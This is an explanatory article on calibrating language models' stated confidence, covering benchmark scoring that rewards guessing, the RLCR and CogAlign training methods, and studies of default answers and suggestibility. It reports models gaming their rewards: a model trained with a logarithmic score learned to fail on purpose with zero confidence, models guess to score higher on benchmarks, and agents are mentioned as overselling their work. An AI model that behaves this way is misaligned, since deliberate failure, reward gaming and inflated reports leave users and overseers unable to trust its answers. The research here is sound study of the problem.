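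Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores higher than "I don't know" even when $p$ is 1/365. For example, a model might reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it averages 64 points and 36 wrong answers.

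Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined score answers this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions may still favor a reply with invented facts over an admission of ignorance.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

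$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of one point, as in AA-Omniscience, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of nine. (For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of two, but the formula gives three.) With a one-point penalty, the guessing model above scores 28 and the one that admits ignorance still scores 60.

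This argument explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why it then reports 95% confidence. Right-or-wrong scoring ignores stated confidence, so a guess gets the same score whether the model reports 10% or 95%. Training has to score the stated confidence to make it accurate.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about a question, answers it, writes an analysis of what might be wrong and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

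$$R=y-(q-y)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. An answer with 100% confidence earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. An answer with 0% confidence earns 0 either way.

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$E[R]=p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

Any gap between $q$ and $p$ lowers the average reward by the square of the gap, so the model does best by stating $p$. Its average reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so it still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With accurate confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16. If the model states 90% confidence in the weaker answer, its average reward falls to 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09.

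Other penalties for inaccurate confidence can reward failure. The logarithmic score, for example, also favors stating the true chance, but its penalty has no upper limit. With that score in place of the squared term, a model that states its true chance earns

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

This is −0.27 when $p$ is 40%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by failing on purpose when its chance of success is below about 65%.

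Damani and colleagues saw this in a small prediction game. The model trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but never right. The model trained with the Brier score got 34.4% right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version was only slightly worse than the Brier version.

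### Accuracy and calibration after training

The researchers trained one version of the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. In two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. For comparison, they also trained models on the same data but rewarded them only for correct answers.

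They tested the HotpotQA models on six other kinds of question and the mathematics models on five. The last two columns of the table show averages over these held-out tests.

| Training data | Model | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, held-out tests | ECE, held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
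| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| | Correct answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On the trained tasks, RLCR lowered accuracy by at most one point and greatly reduced expected calibration error (ECE). MIT EECS's account, *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, reports a reduction in calibration error of up to 90%, which matches the HotpotQA result. On held-out tests, RLCR's ECE was about half that of the models rewarded only for correct answers.

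RLCR made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which a uniform fall in confidence would not have done. On the held-out tests, AUROC was 0.68 for the HotpotQA version of RLCR and 0.50, or chance level, for the model rewarded only for correct answers. Most of the improvement in ECE came from the reward, not from the written analysis. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its held-out ECE rose only from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the correctness-only model for an analysis lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39.

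A separate model trained to judge the answers came close to RLCR on calibration, with an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the held-out tests. But it was worse than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones on the held-out tests, with an AUROC of 0.58, and using it means running a second large model.

### How much overconfidence comes from right-or-wrong rewards?

Isha Puri, a lead researcher quoted by MIT EECS, said that ordinary reinforcement learning makes models "more capable and more overconfident at the same time". The mathematics model's held-out results fit this description, since its accuracy and ECE both rose. On the trained tasks, however, ordinary training reduced ECE because accuracy rose so much.

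Most of the overconfidence was also there before the reinforcement learning. The base model answered 40% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, with an average confidence of roughly 93%. Training on correct answers then pushed its confidence close to 100% on nearly everything, so its ECE on each test was almost equal to its failure rate. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it answered 12% correctly and had an ECE of 0.88.

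Part of the change may come from how the researchers asked for the model's confidence. The model rewarded only for correct answers had never practiced stating its confidence, so they started a sentence about it and let the model fill in the number. When they used RLCR's longer prompt instead, the model's held-out ECE was 0.39, about the same as the base model's 0.40. In similar experiments with OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, ordinary training barely changed held-out ECE. Right-or-wrong rewards evidently don't correct overconfidence, but these experiments are only weak evidence that such rewards cause it.

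### Results on unfamiliar tasks

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate their own success and found that estimates learned on trivia often transferred badly to other tasks. That same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, using its measured accuracy as the training target. RLCR doesn't need this target because it scores each estimate against whether a single answer was correct.

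RLCR's held-out average of 0.21 conceals large differences between tests. The table shows the results for the version trained on HotpotQA.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (trained) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.74 |
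| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 |

ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but very high or very low accuracy shows which one dominated. Only 9% of the CommonsenseQA answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 9 points of the 30-point gap, and the model was mainly underconfident there. By the same reasoning, it was mainly overconfident on SimpleQA. If underconfidence explains nearly all of the first gap and overconfidence nearly all of the second, the model's average confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA. That is a difference of only about 15 points, compared with 79 points in its success rates, which is the hard-easy effect again.

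On CommonsenseQA, RLCR made calibration much worse. The base model's ECE was almost zero because its usual confidence of around 90% happened to match its success rate. Damani and colleagues point out that such a match doesn't show awareness of uncertainty, and the base model's AUROC, at 0.62, was lower than the RLCR model's. But someone who used the RLCR model's stated confidence to decide which answers to check would check many correct ones.

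Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, report better transfer. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA with a method called CogAlign. It samples ten answers to each question and uses them to set a target for the model's stated confidence. Let $s$ be the share of right answers, $a$ the share of replies that decline to answer, and $H$ a measure from 0 to 1 of how scattered the failures are. The target is

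$$\text{target}=\begin{cases}s+0.25\,(1-s)\,H & \text{if } s>0,\\ 0.25\,(1-a)(1-H) & \text{if } s=0.\end{cases}$$

If five of the ten answers are right and the other five all make the same mistake, the target is 50%. If the five wrong answers are all different, the target is about 59%, because no wrong answer is repeated. The model earns a higher reward the closer its stated confidence is to the target, plus a bonus for a correct answer. If the model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, the target is still 25%. Li and colleagues chose this because they want stated confidence to reflect how firmly the model holds a belief, even a false one.

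They compared CogAlign with Rewarding Doubt, a method from 2025 that uses the logarithmic score. The table shows ECE on four tests that neither method was trained on.

| Test | Llama, before | Llama, Rewarding Doubt | Llama, CogAlign | Mistral, before | Mistral, Rewarding Doubt | Mistral, CogAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 0.228 | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.193 | 0.066 | 0.062 |
| SportQA | 0.407 | 0.075 | 0.140 | 0.312 | 0.194 | 0.049 |
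| StrategyQA | 0.254 | 0.087 | 0.033 | 0.225 | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.211 | 0.090 | 0.026 | 0.206 | 0.032 | 0.062 |

CogAlign raised average AUROC across the two models and four tests from 0.565 to 0.673, so it improved discrimination as well as calibration. Llama with CogAlign did worse than Rewarding Doubt on SportQA in both ECE and AUROC, although Li and colleagues write that it beat every alternative on these tests.

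Another experiment used questions that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts, with widely varying answers. Before training, its average confidence on these questions was 9.3 out of 10. CogAlign lowered this to 5.4, while confidence on questions the model always got right stayed above 9. This is a large improvement, but 5.4 is still far too high for questions the model had never answered correctly.

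### Falling back on a default answer

These errors may occur because a model gives a standard response when it doesn't recognize what a question is about. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They call a question unfamiliar if it needs knowledge the base model lacks, even if the training data contains questions of the same kind.

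When a model learns from examples it has no knowledge about, it can't connect each question with its answer. It can still reduce its training error by learning which answers are common among such examples. If $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ the feedback on example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ the training error, the best response that ignores the question is

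$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i).$$

Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this response whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

To test the prediction, the researchers trained two models on multiple-choice questions, changing only the unfamiliar examples. For the first model, the right answers to these examples were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, they were always B or C. Both models answered familiar questions well. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

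The same thing happened when they labeled the unfamiliar trivia examples "I don't know". The trained model gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. A model trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions gave the reply about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar ones. Learning to give the reply to unfamiliar questions therefore depended on which examples had the label, not on how many did.

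Rewards had a similar effect in reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when declining to answer also lost 3 points, but declined when there was no penalty for doing so.

The experiment closest to testing stated confidence used models trained to predict whether a given answer was correct. If all the unfamiliar training examples had correct answers, the model rated unfamiliar answers as correct, whether they were or not. It rated them as wrong if those examples all had wrong answers. So the training data could make the same model overconfident or underconfident about things it didn't know.

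On this account, if a model trained with RLCR can't tell a group of questions apart, it has to state one confidence $q$ for all of them. With an average success rate of $\bar p$, its average reward is $2\bar p q-q^2$, which is highest at $q=\bar p$. It should therefore learn to state its average success rate on the unfamiliar training questions. If that rate were 50%, the model would be 38 points overconfident on a new test where it succeeds 12% of the time, and 41 points underconfident on one where it succeeds 91% of the time. RLCR was overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, as this explanation predicts, although Damani and colleagues did not test it.

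### Suggestibility

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose that when a model knows little about a subject, it may become more confident in a claim because the claim appears in the prompt. They call this suggestibility. For example, a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

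They tested the idea on 1,000 trivia questions with Qwen3 8B. For each question, the model produced ten candidate answers and rated its confidence in each without seeing the others. Its total confidence in these rival answers was often above 100%, and the mean and median totals were both higher for questions it got wrong than for those it got right. But on many of the questions it got wrong, the total was close to zero, so the model did sometimes reject its answers when it lacked the relevant knowledge.

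Their remedy is to divide the model's confidence in an answer by its total confidence in that answer and its rivals:

$$\text{corrected confidence}(c_0)=\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\sum_{c}f(c)\bigr)}.$$

Here $f(c)$ is the model's confidence in claim $c$ when it judges that claim alone. If a model gives 60% each to 1980 and 1990, and 40% each to 1975 and 1985, the total is 200%, so its confidence in 1980 falls to 30%. In practice, a small language model also gives less weight to rival answers that repeat one another or don't contradict the original answer.

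On SimpleQA, the correction lowered GPT-4.1's ECE from 0.547 to 0.164 and raised its AUROC from 0.644 to 0.729. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ECE fell from 0.409 to 0.105. Averaging the corrected confidence with the agreement among repeated answers brought ECE below 0.09 for both models. Results were weaker without access to word probabilities. GPT-4.1's ECE was then 0.161 even with averaging, and its AUROC was 0.605.

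The method requires no training, so it can't overfit to a training task. But dividing by a total of at least 100% can't raise confidence, so the correction alone wouldn't help the RLCR model on CommonsenseQA.

The high totals could come from a fixed default rather than suggestibility. A model that answers 50% for every unfamiliar claim would give ten rival claims a total of 500%, even if putting a claim in the prompt had no effect. One test would be to ask the model how likely it is to know the answer before showing it any candidate. Its confidence should rise once it sees a claim if suggestibility is the cause, but change little if it is using a default.

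### Unfamiliarity or difficulty?

Kang and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by how often the base model failed, and Wang and Stengel-Eskin treated wrong answers as a sign of missing knowledge, so neither study separates unfamiliar questions from difficult ones. Other evidence has the same problem. Models favored their own translations most when translating from languages they were weak in, and the tasks on which Greenblatt saw agents oversell their work were both unusual and very hard.

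A lower success rate increases overconfidence even if stated confidence doesn't change, as in the comparisons of weak and strong models. A fair comparison therefore needs familiar and unfamiliar tasks with the same success rate.

Damani and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their results for individual tests allow a rough version of it. The HotpotQA and mathematics versions of RLCR had similar accuracy on five tests, so difficulty can't explain much of the difference in their calibration.

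| Test | Accuracy, HotpotQA version | ECE | Accuracy, mathematics version | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 89.6% | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | 90.1% | 0.34 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.06 | 61.0% | 0.10 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.16 | 43.3% | 0.10 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.34 | 12.0% | 0.54 |

The version whose training was closer to the test generally had the lower ECE. On GSM8K, which resembles only the mathematics version's training data, that version's ECE was lower by 0.08. On SimpleQA, the HotpotQA version, which was trained on factual questions with missing evidence, had a much lower ECE than the mathematics version. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to worsen calibration even when accuracy stays about the same. It didn't worsen discrimination on GSM8K, where the HotpotQA version had the higher AUROC (0.74 compared with 0.63).

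Unfamiliarity also appears to harm calibration more when the success rate is high. The mathematics version got about 90% right on both GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, but its ECE was 0.12 on GSM8K, the familiar test, and 0.34 on CommonsenseQA. Unfamiliarity made little difference at success rates near 60%, where the HotpotQA version had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.06 on TriviaQA. One would expect this if a model can recognize easy questions of a familiar kind but states middling confidence on unfamiliar ones, because middling confidence is close to accurate when the success rate is also middling.

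CogAlign's good transfer fits this account. With Llama, it averaged 70.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.075 on the trained tasks, and 69.4% and 0.066 on the held-out ones. Unfamiliarity had no apparent ill effect, but the success rates on the held-out tests all lay between 59% and 78%, so a model that always stated about 70% confidence would have been fairly well calibrated on them. These tests therefore don't show how well calibrated CogAlign would be on an unfamiliar task that it nearly always fails.

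The comparisons between the two RLCR versions are rough because they rest on one reported model for each kind of training data, the HotpotQA version had longer instructions for analyzing its uncertainty, and the tests differ in format. The base model may also have seen similar questions during its original training, so "unfamiliar" here means only that the confidence training didn't include these tasks.

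A better experiment would have a model attempt every question many times, then compare its confidence on familiar and unfamiliar questions with the same success rate, such as 20%, 50% or 90%. If the model defaults to about 50% confidence on unfamiliar questions, it should be overconfident on those it usually gets wrong and underconfident on those it usually gets right. If suggestibility is the main cause, the model should be more confident on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones at every success rate.
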